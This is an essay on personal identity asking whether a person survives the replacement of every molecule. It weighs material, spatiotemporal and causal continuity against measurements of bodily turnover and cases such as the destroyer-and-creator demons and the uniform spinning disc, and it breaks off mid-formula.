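# Does a person survive the replacement of every molecule by an exact copy? Causal and spatiotemporal continuity as tests of identity

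## The question and the three kinds of continuity

In metaphysics, the problem of personal identity over time is what it takes for a person to continue existing. A woman of eighty differs from the girl in her class photograph in size, memory and character, and philosophers since antiquity have asked what makes them the same person. One way to test an answer is to imagine a change that leaves everything looking the same. Suppose a process replaces every molecule in a person's body with another of exactly the same kind, in exactly the same position. Whoever is there afterwards has the same scars and memories, and finishes the sentence that the person before the replacement began. Is this the original person, or someone else exactly like them?

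The word "same" can refer to numerical or qualitative identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* defines numerical identity as the relation that each thing bears to itself and to nothing else, and qualitative identity as perfect similarity. Two new coins may be perfectly similar but numerically distinct, while a car that gets dented is numerically the same car despite the change in its qualities. To persist is to exist at more than one time as numerically the same thing. In the molecular exchange, perfect similarity is stipulated, so the open question is whether the person afterwards is numerically identical to the person before. An exact copy here means a distinct thing with the same intrinsic properties as the original, such as mass, shape and the arrangement of parts. The new molecules are exact copies of the old ones, but calling the resulting person an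 exact copy would assume that the original person did not persist.

People also say that someone "is not the same person" since an illness or a bereavement. They mean that her character has changed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that the remark presupposes she herself lived through it. Evidence of identity is also distinct from identity itself. A court may rightly convict on a fingerprint match, but the match doesn't make the accused the culprit, since a person could survive without fingers and somebody else could have the same prints. Similarly, no test on the body would reveal the replacement of its molecules, but it doesn't follow that there was nothing to find.

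Philosophers also distinguish identity from what matters in survival, which is the relation to a future person that makes it reasonable to care about her as one cares about oneself. The Stanford entry illustrates this with an operation in which surgeons will put one person's brain into another person's head. The patient who wakes will be in terrible pain unless one of the two pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, the natural answer is that the one who will *be* the patient has a reason to pay. Derek Parfit and others have argued that identity has no such importance in itself, and that a person could have the same reason for concern about someone who merely continued her mental life. A philosopher who accepts this could decide that replacing a person's molecules creates a new person and still deny that the original person has anything to fear from it.

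### Matter, path and cause

Three kinds of link might join the person before the exchange to the person after it.

Material continuity is a chain of stages in which each shares most of its matter with the next, even if the first and last share none. Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, gives the example of a red car bought eight years earlier. Its owner has since changed a taillight bulb at least a dozen times, worn out two sets of tyres and replaced the brakes and exhaust, but each stage of the car passed most of its matter to the next. Material continuity fails when someone drops a cup and sets out another from the same box, because no matter passes from one to the other. Sharing the original matter is a different relation, and it can hold after the object is gone. If a silver teapot is turned into photographic emulsion, the silver atoms still exist but the teapot does not. A living thing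 can also outlast its original matter. Armstrong (1980), in *Identity Through Time*, quotes John Locke's remark that a plant stays the same plant while it partakes of one life, though that life passes to new particles of matter.

Spatiotemporal continuity is an unbroken path through space and time, occupied at every point by a thing of the same kind, with only small differences between nearby stages. A tennis ball in a rally follows such a path. No such path connects a ball lost over the fence to the new one a player takes from the tin, however alike they are. Hawley, in *Sticking Stages Together*, uses tennis balls to show why likeness cannot replace a path. If somebody dips a green ball in purple paint, many other balls will resemble its earlier self more closely than it does.

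Causal continuity is a chain in which each later state depends causally on the states before it. For example, a car door has a dent today because it had one yesterday. A spot of torchlight sliding across a wall follows an unbroken path but lacks causal continuity, because the torch lights each patch of wall directly and the spot's brightness at one point doesn't depend on its brightness at the last. A photocopied page does depend causally on the original for its contents, even though the two sheets share no matter and no unbroken path of pages connects them.

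### From a path to a criterion

A criterion of identity is a statement of what it takes for something at one time to be the same thing as something at another. Ideally, its conditions are necessary, so that nothing persists without meeting them, and sufficient, so that whatever meets them persists. Swartz builds a criterion from the idea of a path, and the failures of earlier versions explain its final form.

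Following a single path through space and time is not enough for identity, because different things can occupy the path in succession, as when a coach miraculously takes the place of a pumpkin. Requiring the object at every point of the path to be exactly like the object at the start is too strong, because it rules out change, and a watch that got a scratch would count as a different watch.

To repair this, the second version of the criterion requires each object on the path to be similar to every object in its neighbourhood. Swartz uses neighbourhoods because, if time is continuous, there are infinitely many moments between any two, so no stage comes just before another. A neighbourhood is the set of points on the path within some distance of a given point, where that distance is small compared with the distance between the two ends. Objects are similar if they are exactly alike, differ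 very slightly in their properties, or have virtually all the same parts.

This version is too weak. Small differences add up, and a metalworker could turn a paper-punch into a writing pen by steps too slight to notice. Similarity between neighbours is not transitive: each stage may be similar to the next while the last is nothing like the first. Identity is transitive, so if the first stage is the same thing as the second, and the second the same thing as the third, the first and third are the same thing as well. Nor would it help to require only that the two ends be of one kind, for the pen might become a bracelet, the bracelet a scalpel, and the scalpel a paper-punch again. What Swartz adds is sameness of kind all the way along. The strengthened criterion comes to this:

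An object O₂ is numerically identical with an earlier object O₁ if and only if a path through space and time joins them, and at every point on that path there is an object that (i) is similar to the objects at neighbouring points on the path and (ii) is the same kind of thing as O₁.

Swartz states the criterion with "if and only if" but later calls it only a necessary condition, and a defeasible one, meaning that other considerations can override it. Collections are one exception. If every book in a private library is replaced with a different title, the original library no longer exists, even if the shelves held books throughout, although a navy could arguably replace every ship in a fleet one by one and still have the same fleet. The criterion is also vague wherever kinds are vague. Suppose one factory rebuilds a Volkswagen piece by piece into a Peugeot, and another rebuilds the Peugeot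 into a Volkswagen. There has been a car at every point, but not a Volkswagen at every point. Swartz doubts that any argument could settle whether the last car is the same car as the first.

Swartz nonetheless considers continuity of path a more basic test of identity than sameness of parts. To identify a thing by its parts, one must first identify the parts, which are physical objects too. If their identity depended on the identity of their own parts, the regress would never end, so at some point one has to identify a thing by following its path. Describing the exchange as putting "different molecules" into the body already relies on this test, because the molecules are exactly alike and only their histories distinguish them.

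The clause about kinds goes back to Wiggins (1967), who argued in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* that nobody can follow a thing through time without knowing what sort of thing it is. Words like "object" or "space-occupier" don't help, because they don't settle which changes a thing can survive. Suppose a visitor breaks a jug and glues the bits together as a coffee pot. Someone following the collection of bits will find it still on the table, but someone following the jug will find that the jug is gone. Wiggins called the requirement of spatiotemporal continuity "quite empty until we say continuity under what concept".

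John Doe stops being a boy without ceasing to exist, but he is a human being for as long as he exists. Wiggins calls "boy" a phase-sortal and "human being" a substance-concept, and holds that only the substance-concept determines what its bearer can survive. If any concept could determine this, a thing would continue to exist as long as anything occupied its place, and there would be no difference between continuing to exist and being replaced. Wiggins also treats "person" and "human body" as different concepts, so tracing a person over time may give a different result from tracing a body. For persons, Wiggins proposes a partly causal condition. A person continues where everything causally necessary and sufficient for her characteristic functioning, including memory, continues in one organised parcel, and no part of it splits off to function by itself.

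Some philosophers think that kinds matter much less than this. Marjorie Price imagined a terrier, Rover, who comes back from Mars and over six months, under constant observation, turns into a shapeless mass of cells. Price held that the mass is Rover, though no longer a dog. Swartz responds that Rover ceased to exist somewhere along the way, and that even if the mass *were* Rover, both would belong to some kind of living thing for which English has no name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) describes Justin Mooney's recent and more general version of Price's position, on which being a statue is only a phase of something that existed before the sculptor began and may exist after the statue is squashed. This dispute makes little difference to a molecular exchange that happens on the spot, because both sides can agree that a human being, or something just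 like one, is there at every moment.

### Causation within a thing and causation through a record

Swartz's formula does not mention causes, so it cannot distinguish one lasting object from a continuous series of separately created ones. Swartz describes a medieval doctrine on which no physical object lasts longer than an instant. At each moment God creates a new object so like the last that observers take the series for a single lasting thing. If this were true of a painting in a gallery, there would be a painting at every point along an unbroken path, with no discernible difference between neighbours. The series would therefore meet the formula's test for being one painting, even though the doctrine implies that there are infinitely many.

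The problem can be stated without theology. Vander Laan, in *Persistence and Divine Conservation*, considers an object that ceases entirely to exist and is replaced by an exact duplicate, with no moment in between at which neither exists. Nobody would notice the replacement. One proposed difference from ordinary persistence is that when an object persists, its existing now is at least part of the reason it exists a moment later, while in seamless replacement the original's existence contributes nothing to the duplicate's. Vander Laan calls the claim behind this proposal the immanent causation thesis: necessarily, if a thing exists at any time after its first moment, its existence then depends causally on its having existed earlier.

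Hawley reaches a similar view by a different route. Someone can trace a porridge-filled path across a cauldron without following a single blob of porridge. The rigorous form of the example, which Hawley takes from David Armstrong and Saul Kripke, is a disc made of perfectly uniform stuff with no atoms in it. A complete record of how the disc is at each moment, leaving out any relation between things that exist at different moments, would be the same whether the disc was spinning or still. Each segment stays in place if the disc is still and moves in a circle if it is spinning. But both sorts of path are full of disc-stuff, with no gaps and no difference from one point to the next, so a criterion that considers only paths and likeness cannot pick out the one that a single segment follows. Hawley proposes that a later stage of a segment depends causally on certain earlier stages and not on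 others, and that this dependence singles out the right path.

One may reply that there is no fact about whether such a disc spins. Hawley grants that this reply is coherent but finds its consequences peculiar, since there would also be no fact about what would have happened if someone had touched the disc or splashed paint on it. That seems hard to accept, and the disc is good evidence that an unbroken path is not sufficient for identity, at least for things made of uniform stuff. It is less clear how far this result applies to human bodies, which are far from uniform.

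If a causal link is necessary, the next question is what kind. Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, reports that most metaphysicians accept some causal element in the identity of things over time, but adds that not just any causal dependence seems to be enough. In immanent causation, a thing's own earlier states bring about its later states without passing through anything outside it. A top, for example, is spinning now because it was spinning a moment ago. In causation through a record, somebody scans or knows the original and makes the copy from that information. If a joiner measures a chair, burns it and builds another to the same measurements, the second chair depends on the first through a notebook and the joiner's hands. Zimmerman places a blueprint in the mind of God and the memory banks of a *Star Trek* teleporter in this second category.

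Immanent causation allows for outside influences. A living body needs air and food, and the thesis requires only that its earlier states be *among* the causes of its later ones. A more serious problem is that Vander Laan defines immanent causation as the causation of an object's state by another state of that same object. We would have to know already that the person after the exchange is the person before it in order to call the causation immanent, so the definition alone cannot tell us whether they are the same person. A useful criterion needs something we can check independently, namely whether the influence stays at every step within the process that makes up the body or leaves it and comes back. The story of the exchanged molecules does not yet specify this. A process that swaps molecules while the heart beats and the nerves fire might let the body's earlier states produce its later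 ones directly, whereas a machine that maps the body, clears the space and fills it again from the map would not.

### What a person is, and how cases test a criterion

The answer may also depend on what sort of thing a person is. Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism, so a person survives the replacement if the organism does. Others think a person is something like a brain, so the molecules outside the skull matter only indirectly. On psychological-continuity views, a later person is the same as an earlier one if she inherits the earlier one's memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for thought in the right way. Most writers on the subject since the early twentieth century have accepted some version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they disagree about whether the inheritance requires some underlying physical continuity. A fourth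 group holds that a person is a soul, which has no molecules, or a soul joined to a body.

There are also two standard views of what it is to persist. On the endurance view, a thing is wholly present at each time it exists, as people ordinarily suppose of a bottle or a friend. On the perdurance view, a thing extends through time much as it extends through space, and has a different temporal part at each time, as a football match has a first and second half. Hawley prefers a variant on which what people call a chair or a person is a single momentary stage, suitably related to other stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* also mentions mixed views, on which organisms, for instance, might lack temporal parts while ocean waves have them.

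Choosing between endurance and temporal parts changes the wording of the problem more than its substance. Believers in endurance ask whether the person wholly present before the exchange is the one wholly present after it. Believers in temporal parts ask whether the stages before and after belong to one person. Some of them hold that any collection of things, however scattered, makes up a further thing, so they will say that *something* lasts through the exchange regardless. But as Vander Laan observes, that thing might be the sum of two people, one existing after the other, so the question of whether it is a single person remains.

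Philosophers try to answer the question by constructing cases in which some of the continuities hold and others fail. Teletransportation, for example, preserves a causal link without a continuous path. If the traveller survives, a continuous path is not necessary for survival. If she does not, that sort of causal link is not sufficient by itself, though it might be sufficient in combination with a continuous path, which would need to be tested with another case. A single case can refute the claim that a kind of continuity is necessary or sufficient for survival, but no number of cases can prove it.

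Everything then depends on the verdicts, which are open to dispute, as Price and Swartz's disagreement over Rover shows. Anticriterialists go further and deny that there are any informative necessary and sufficient conditions to discover. Hawley considers a banana that vanishes from one spot and a banana just like it that appears in another, its state depending on the first banana's in the way that a thing's later states usually depend on its earlier ones. Either one banana has jumped or a second has replaced it. In the actual world people are guided by the path and by immanent causation together, and Hawley sees no clear answer about what they would say, or ought to say, if only one of the two were present.

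## How much of a living body is replaced in ordinary life

Something like this replacement of molecules happens gradually to every living person. Bodies build food, water and air into their tissues while they break down and excrete older material, so a person shares less and less matter with her earlier self over the years. Meanwhile she follows an unbroken path through space and time, and her body's earlier states cause its later ones. Even the instructions for new parts, a kind of record, are inside the body, because a cell assembles each new protein from its own DNA. Ordinary life is therefore a test of whether a person can survive the loss of her original matter while spatiotemporal and causal continuity hold. The strength of that test depends on how much of the matter is replaced.

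### The seven-year claim

Many people have heard that the body renews itself completely every seven years. Shields (2024), in *Your body renews itself every seven years*, found the claim in John Dos Passos's novel *Manhattan Transfer* (1925), in a scene set before the First World War, but could not trace it further back.

A similar claim, that the body replaces about 98 percent of its atoms every year, comes from Paul Aebersold, a radioisotope specialist at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, who made it in an annual report of the Smithsonian Institution (1953). He based it on tracer studies, in which researchers could, for example, give someone table salt containing radioactive sodium and follow the radiation around the body with a Geiger counter. Aebersold also reported that the body exchanges half its sodium atoms in a week or two and half its carbon atoms in a month or two. He compared the body to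 a regiment that keeps its size and form while soldiers join, change posts and leave.

Time's *The Fleeting Flesh* reported the figure to general readers, with some exceptions. Aebersold thought that iron and some brain tissue remained much longer than water, and he put the share that lasted a year at 2 percent. Later accounts sometimes left out the exceptions. Kestenbaum (2007), on American public radio, gave the 98 percent as fact and asked whether people are new people each year. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga wrote in *Against Materialism* that, according to current science, our bodies replace all their matter over a period of years, and our brains do so much faster.

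Aebersold's figure may be roughly right for a body that is about 70 percent water, but it doesn't support Plantinga's version. An experiment lasting weeks measures the atoms that move within weeks, so projecting its result to longer periods assumes that all the carbon in a body behaves like the carbon that moved.

### Cells, molecules and atoms

The body replaces its cells, molecules and atoms at different rates. A neuron can live for eighty years, while most of its proteins last for days. A molecule can outlast some of its own atoms, because certain hydrogen atoms in DNA and proteins constantly exchange with hydrogen in the surrounding water. Atoms can also outlast cells, because the body reuses most of the iron from dead red blood cells in new ones. Every cell comes from the division of an older one, so no cell starts out made entirely of new matter.

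The highest replacement figures in popular accounts are for cells. In *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, Sender and Milo (2021) combined data on the number, mass and lifespan of all the major cell types, and estimated that a person replaces about 330 billion cells a day, weighing about 80 grams in total. At that rate, it takes 80 to 100 days for the body to produce as many cells as it contains, which Fischetti, in *Scientific American*, called "the equivalent of a new you". But close to 90 percent of the replaced cells are blood cells, so the body is mostly replacing the same small part of itself repeatedly.

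Cell replacement is uneven across tissues even when measured by mass. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021), people make their own weight in new cells in a year and a half, but about nine-tenths of that mass is blood and gut lining. Fat and muscle cells make up about 72 percent of the body's cell mass, and Fischetti gives their average lifespans as 12 and 50 years.

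For molecules and atoms, the usual measure is a half-life. Suppose that every molecule of a certain kind has the same chance of leaving the body on any given day, however long it has been there. The fraction of the original molecules left after time *t* is then

2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of ten days, close to the eight that Aebersold gave for water, the originals go quickly. With a half-life of eight years, they do not.

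| Time elapsed | Left with a half-life of ten days | Left with a half-life of eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93% | 99.98% |
| 30 days | 12.5% | 99.3% |
| 1 year | about 1 in 100 billion | 92% |
| 10 years | effectively none | 42% |
| 80 years | effectively none | 0.1% |

An adult body contains about 10²⁷ water molecules. At a half-life of ten days, the expected number of original molecules falls below one after about ninety half-lives, or two and a half years, so the popular seven-year claim is true of water. It is false of any material with a half-life of eight years, because more than half of the material remains after seven years. Even after eighty years, a gram of carbon replaced at that rate would retain about 5 × 10¹⁹ of its original atoms. A material must have a half-life of about a year or less to be 99 percent replaced in seven years.

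The formula also shows the problem with projecting Aebersold's rates forward. If all the body's carbon had a half-life of two months, 1.6 percent would remain after a year, which fits his estimate. After twenty years, none of the original carbon atoms would remain. But biologists have since found carbon that stays in people's bodies for much longer than twenty years.

### Dating cells with carbon from bomb tests

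Above-ground nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s roughly doubled the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the atmosphere. After the 1963 test ban treaty, the excess over the natural level fell by half about every eleven years. The oceans and living things absorbed some of it, but *Variation in Human Bone Collagen Turnover Among Skeletal Elements*, from January 2026, attributes most of the decline to fossil fuels, which release carbon with very little carbon-14. Plants take carbon from the air, and people eat the plants or the animals that fed on them. The carbon in whatever a body builds in a given year therefore has about the same proportion of carbon-14 as the carbon in that year's air.

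Spalding, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2005), in *Retrospective birth dating of cells*, used carbon-14 to estimate the age of human cells. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and after its last division it keeps that DNA almost unchanged. The carbon-14 level in the DNA should therefore match the level in the air in the year the cell formed. The team checked this on cells of known age. The level in short-lived white blood cells matched the air in the year of sampling, and the level in preserved brain tissue from infants who had died long before matched the air shortly after their birth.

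They then dated tissue from adults. In three people with an average age of about 35, the cells of the small intestine averaged 10.7 years old, even though the cells that line it last about five days. Muscle cells from between the ribs of two people in their late thirties averaged 15.1 years old. The samples were small, but they show that a body contains cells of very different ages.

To date brain cells, the team tagged a protein in the nuclei of neurons with a fluorescent antibody, then used a machine to separate those nuclei from the nuclei of other cells. In the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, the neurons were as old as the person, within the method's error of two years, while the other cells were much younger. People born before the bomb tests provided a more sensitive check, because any neurons formed later would have contained extra carbon-14. The team found no sign of it.

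Other parts of the brain do gain cells after birth. *Evidence for postnatal neurogenesis in the human amygdala* reports the same measurement in five people aged 44 to 86. Amygdala DNA from those born before the carbon-14 peak contained more carbon-14 than the air did at their birth, and DNA from those born after the peak contained less. Both differences mean that some of the amygdala's cells formed after birth.

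The cortical results apply to atoms as well as cells, because the carbon atoms that the team counted had been in place since the DNA formed. Spalding and colleagues concluded from known mutation rates that DNA repair could not have replaced many of them. So the claim that brains quickly replace all their matter is false. But the amount that stays is small, since a human cell contains about 6.5 picograms of DNA and a brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, which puts the total weight of their DNA at a little over half a gram.

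Teeth keep more of their original material. Enamel forms in childhood and the body never renews it, so it is useful for identifying the dead. In *Analysis of 14C, 13C and Aspartic Acid Racemization in Teeth and Bones*, Teglind, Dawidson and colleagues (2021) dated tooth crowns from unknown remains. In nine cases where investigators later identified the person, the estimated date of birth was off by 1.2 years on average. Estimates from age-related changes in the skeleton can span ten years, according to the dental review *Windows into the past*.

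### Molecules that stay

Even a cell as old as the body it belongs to has replaced most of its contents other than its DNA. The average protein in a mammal has a half-life of one or two days, according to studies cited in *Identification of Long-Lived Proteins Reveals Exceptional Stability of Essential Cellular Structures* (Toyama, Savas and colleagues, 2013). To look for exceptions, Toyama's team fed female rats a diet in which all the nitrogen was nitrogen-15, a heavy but harmless form, so that their pups grew up with heavy nitrogen in their proteins. Six weeks after birth, the pups switched to ordinary food. Any protein that still contained heavy nitrogen months later had to date, at least in part, from early life.

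After six months, the team identified 37 long-lived proteins in the brain, out of more than 11,500 it could detect. Many belonged to large structures in the cell nucleus. About half of one protein in the nuclear pores, the channels through which molecules enter and leave the nucleus, was still original. Ninety percent of one form of histone, a protein around which DNA winds, was also original. If that histone kept disappearing at the same rate, its half-life would be about three and a half years, longer than most rats live.

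Their position seems to protect these proteins. Cells make two pore proteins, Nup96 and Nup98, as a single chain and then cut it in two, so they produce both at exactly the same rate. After six months some of the original Nup96 remained, but all the original Nup98 had gone. Nup96 is part of the pore's scaffold, whereas Nup98 sits at the edge and moves about freely. The cells kept making new Nup96, and Toyama and colleagues infer that the cells quickly broke down the copies that were not built into a pore. But even the scaffold's parts were slowly replaced.

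The number of proteins that count as long-lived depends on how long researchers track them. *Long-lived proteins and DNA as candidate predictive biomarkers for tissue associated diseases* reports 2,113 in mouse tissues and blood plasma, but covers only the first 89 days of life. *Exceptional longevity of mammalian ovarian and oocyte macromolecules throughout the reproductive lifespan* reports 33 in mouse ovaries six months after a change of diet and 15 after ten months. Some proteins seem to last a lifetime. *The maintenance of oocytes in the mammalian ovary involves extreme protein longevity* describes many that persisted for fifteen months, nearly the whole lifespan of the mice.

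Mature fibre cells in the lens of the eye have lost the machinery for making and breaking down proteins, so their crystallin proteins have half-lives of years in humans.

Long-lived RNA was a more surprising discovery, because cells usually make RNA for temporary use. Zocher, McCloskey and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong persistence of nuclear RNAs in the mouse brain*, gave newborn mice a modified building block of RNA that a fluorescent dye could later attach to. Some of the RNA from those first days was still in the nuclei of certain brain cells two years later, in animals that typically live for two and a half. ISTA, the Austrian institute whose president co-wrote the study, adds in *Nerve Cells "Old at Heart"* (2024) that the amount had fallen slightly after one year. When the team reduced this RNA in cultured cells, the tightly packed regions of the genome lost their normal structure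 and the cells became less viable.

The rat and mouse results may not carry over to humans in detail, since a molecule that lasts two years in a mouse brain may not last eighty in a human one. The best evidence of lifelong retention in humans is still the carbon in neuronal DNA and in teeth.

### One life in changing matter

John Locke had none of these measurements, but he assumed that living things change their matter and built his account of their identity around it. In the chapter on identity that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he contrasted an oak with a mass of matter. A mass is just particles stuck together in any way, and if one leaves, what remains is a different mass. An oak is an arrangement of particles that can take in nourishment and distribute it to form wood, bark and leaves. It remains the same oak as long as that organisation continues in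 one life, even as its particles change.

Locke treated animals in the same way. He compared an animal to a watch whose parts somebody constantly repairs and adds to, except that the animal's motion comes from within. A human being, considered as an animal, continues through "constantly fleeting particles of matter" that successively join one living body. Locke did not think this settled the identity of *persons*, which he tied to consciousness. His account of organisms supports a person's survival through turnover only if the person is an organism, as animalists believe, or if her consciousness continues with the organism.

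Peter van Inwagen, a contemporary metaphysician, gives life an even larger role. As Plantinga summarises his view, the only material objects are elementary particles and living things, so particles arranged in the shape of a table do not make up a further object. Particles make up something only when they take part in a life, a complex event that maintains itself by drawing in new particles and expelling others. Van Inwagen compares a life to a storm of atoms whose membership is always changing. On this view, a change of matter does not threaten an animal's identity, since an animal that stopped exchanging matter would be dead.

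One might naturally add that an organism exists exactly as long as its particular life goes on. Plantinga discusses this addition but takes care not to attribute all of it to van Inwagen. It explains why turnover is harmless, but it also raises the question of what makes today's life the same event as yesterday's. If the answer is that each stage of the process causes the next in the same body, then this account relies on causal and spatiotemporal continuity, applied to a particular kind of thing. That still leaves open whether a life could continue through a far more violent change of matter than any that occurs naturally.

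### What turnover proves

The argument from turnover is that a person can remain numerically the same person without keeping most of her matter. A woman of eighty is the same person she was at eight, even though her body has almost none of the matter it had then.

The measurements support the second premise, provided it reads "almost no matter" rather than "none". The first premise comes from ordinary belief, and some philosophers reject it. They hold that, strictly speaking, nothing survives the loss of a part, and that we call the woman and the girl the same only in a loose sense.

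Van Inwagen takes seriously an argument for this strict view. Suppose Ann loses one atom between breakfast and lunch. All the atoms that made her up at breakfast still exist at lunch, though one is now across the room. If the same atoms always make up the same thing, then Ann at lunch is still made up of all those atoms, including the stray one. But the woman eating lunch does not have the stray atom as a part, so she is not Ann.

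Van Inwagen denies that the atoms that made up an animal at breakfast still make up anything at lunch. They are no longer all caught up in one life, and he sees no reason to think that any scattered collection of things makes up a further thing. He also denies that the same atoms must always make up the same object. A cat's atoms might, by coincidence, once have made up a prehistoric fish, and the cat would still not be that fish.

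This reply seems good, at least for living things. The strict view also implies that nobody lives through a single breath, which is a serious objection to it. If the view were true, a person would have no special reason to fear the molecular exchange, because an ordinary morning would just as surely end her existence.

The argument from turnover shows that a person need not keep her original matter, but it leaves open whether she needs material continuity, in which each stage of her body shares most of its matter with the next. Ordinary turnover never breaks this continuity. Even the body's water, with a half-life of ten days, loses only about 7 percent of its original molecules in a day, and the rest of the body changes more slowly. Surviving a replacement that takes decades also does not show that a person could survive the same replacement in an instant. Plantinga accepts that ordinary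 turnover is harmless but argues that fast enough replacement would destroy the body.

Someone who thinks that identity requires *some* original matter can also point to the long-lived molecules and say that people survive turnover because a core remains, such as the DNA in their neurons. Measurements of turnover do not refute this, since biologists who looked for such a core in the cortex found one in the people they studied.

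She would still need to say which matter belongs to the core and why it matters so much. Enamel and the lens are poor candidates, because people survive losing their teeth and routinely have lenses removed in cataract surgery. Neuronal DNA is more promising, since people need their neurons to think and remember. But a person's DNA has nearly the same sequence throughout her body, and the pattern of connections between neurons more plausibly distinguishes her memories. That pattern depends on proteins, most of which the body replaces within weeks. *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues* reports that only about 5 percent of proteins in the mouse cortex have lifetimes of more than about 26 days.

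In the experiment on long-lived RNA, cells did badly with less of it, which shows that they need RNA of that kind. An exact copy in the same position would presumably work as well, so the experiment doesn't seem to help her. She could fairly answer that keeping a cell healthy is different from keeping a person in existence, but then she cannot use the biology as evidence for her view.

The liver is a problem for the view that an animal persists only if some core of its material is never replaced. Toyama and colleagues found no long-lived proteins in the rats' livers, where the cells had probably turned over within six months. Most people would still say that each rat had the same liver throughout. If an organ can persist without such a core, it is hard to see why an animal could not.

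## Every molecule replaced at once, in the same place

In ordinary turnover, each stage of a person's body shares most of its matter with the next. Suppose instead that at noon all the matter in Ruth's body ceases to exist at once, and matter exactly like it appears in the same place and arrangement. Ruth was pouring tea at the time, and the pouring continues without interruption.

Someone is holding the teapot at every moment. If time is continuous, the old matter can't have a last moment if the new matter has a first one. If those moments were the same, both lots of matter would fill one place together, and if they were different, the place would be empty at the moments between them. We can avoid this by supposing that the old matter exists at every moment before noon, and the new matter from noon onwards. A living human being then occupies every point on the path, and the bodies just before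 and just after noon differ no more than Ruth's body ordinarily differs from one instant to the next. Swartz's criterion requires an unbroken path, one kind of thing all the way along it, and similarity between neighbouring points. By the letter of that criterion, this is one person throughout.

Material continuity breaks completely at noon. Whether causal continuity breaks too depends on where the new matter comes from.

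### Where the new body comes from

A machine might build the new body from a scan of Ruth taken shortly before noon. It calculates where each of her molecules will be when the old body vanishes and puts an exact copy of the molecule there.

Or a being with the power to create people might make the body without knowing that Ruth exists. It decides to create a woman of a certain description at noon in that kitchen, and the description happens to fit Ruth down to the last molecule. The creator's decision caused the new body, but Ruth had no influence on that decision.

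The replacement could also happen without any agent, if particles came into existence at random and happened to form exactly Ruth's arrangement. This is extremely improbable but not contradictory, and a criterion of identity is supposed to cover every possible case.

Nobody in the kitchen could tell which of these had happened, including the woman with the teapot, who would seem to remember Ruth's breakfast in every case. The cases differ in what would have happened if Ruth had been different. If she had burnt her thumb that morning, the machine would have copied the burn, so the woman after noon would have had it too. The creator or the random particles would still have produced a healthy thumb, which would not have matched Ruth's.

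In another version, closer to ordinary life, the old matter itself brings about the new. Suppose it is a law of nature that when matter of a certain sort vanishes, it causes exactly similar matter to appear in its place. Then a burnt thumb before noon leads to a burnt thumb after it, with no scanner or stored information in between.

| Source of the new matter | Unbroken path | Shares most of its matter with the stage before | Depends causally on the stage before |
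|---|---|---|---|
| Food and air, in ordinary turnover | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the body |
| The old matter itself | Yes | No | Yes, directly |
| A machine with a record | Yes | No | Yes, through the record |
| A creator who knows nothing of Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Chance | Yes | No | No |

### The destroyer and the creator

Sider (2000), in *Recent Work on Identity Over Time*, describes a case that goes back to Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker. One demon annihilates a person, and a second demon happens to create an exact duplicate, memories included, at exactly the same place and time. In Armstrong's 1980 version, the destroyer and the creator are deities. Shoemaker had used machines that destroy and produce tables a year earlier, so the problem isn't specific to people.

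Sider uses the story against a simple psychological criterion. Under this criterion, two stages belong to the same person if a series of stages connects them and each stage seems to remember what happened to the one before. The duplicate meets this criterion and lies on an unbroken path from the original, yet many people judge that the original person no longer exists. If they are right, apparent memory and an unbroken path are not sufficient for survival, even together.

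The judgement has some support beyond a first reaction to the story. If the second demon had done nothing, Ruth would be gone. He made a woman, and if he had made her in another town, hardly anyone would have taken her for Ruth. Neither demon did anything to keep Ruth in existence. If she survives, it is because two unrelated acts happened to coincide.

A defender of the path could object to the word "annihilates". The demon annihilates Ruth's *matter*, but people outlive their matter, so saying that he annihilates *Ruth* assumes the conclusion. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but even when the story is told in neutral terms, it is odd for survival to depend entirely on coincidence.

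A more serious limitation is that the replacement at noon breaks two kinds of continuity. None of the matter carries over, and nothing about the new body depends on the old one. Philosophers have usually blamed the death in such cases on the missing causal connection. In *A Puzzle About Persistence*, Carroll and Wentz (2003) call it a widely held doctrine that identity over time has causal commitments, and cite Shoemaker, Armstrong, Zimmerman and Chris Swoyer (*Causation and Identity*, 1984). Vander Laan, using a list of Zimmerman's, adds Bertrand Russell, Peter van Inwagen and Peter Unger. But someone who thinks survival requires material continuity can agree that Ruth is dead and blame the missing matter instead. To separate the two explanations, we need one case in which only the matter carries over and another in which only the causal connection does.

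### The uniform disc again

A disc made of perfectly uniform matter has the same moment-by-moment record whether it is spinning or still, and it loses no matter in either case. Material continuity can't settle which it is doing, because anyone who knew which earlier segment shares its matter with a later one would already know whether the disc had turned. *Matter, motion, and Humean supervenience* (1989) raises the same difficulty for flowing rivers, if we imagine water that is uniform down to its individual points.

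The example became famous as a threat to David Lewis's doctrine of Humean supervenience, which holds that the world is "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact" and that everything else depends on how those facts are arranged in space and time. The two discs seem to have the same arrangement of local facts, even though only one of them spins.

Lewis replied by limiting the doctrine to worlds like ours, where matter comes in particles. As Sider reports it, Lewis argued that only worlds with uniform matter need anything extra, so the doctrine could still hold in the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* calls this a poor reason for treating the doctrine as contingent. Hawley (2001), in *How Things Persist*, objects that a disc made of atoms rotates in the same way as a smooth one, although its rotation is easier to detect.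 If momentary states don't determine the smooth disc's rotation, they don't determine the atomic disc's either. She also thinks it is arbitrary for Lewis to appeal to the atomic structure of matter only where it helps him, since he set out to defend the doctrine against philosophical objections while conceding that quantum mechanics might refute it.

Other philosophers have looked for a momentary difference that the record left out. The obvious candidate is velocity. Why not note, for each segment at each instant, how fast it is moving? The difficulty is in the definition. The velocity of a segment at time *t* is

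v(t) = lim (h→0) [x(t + h) − x(t)] / h

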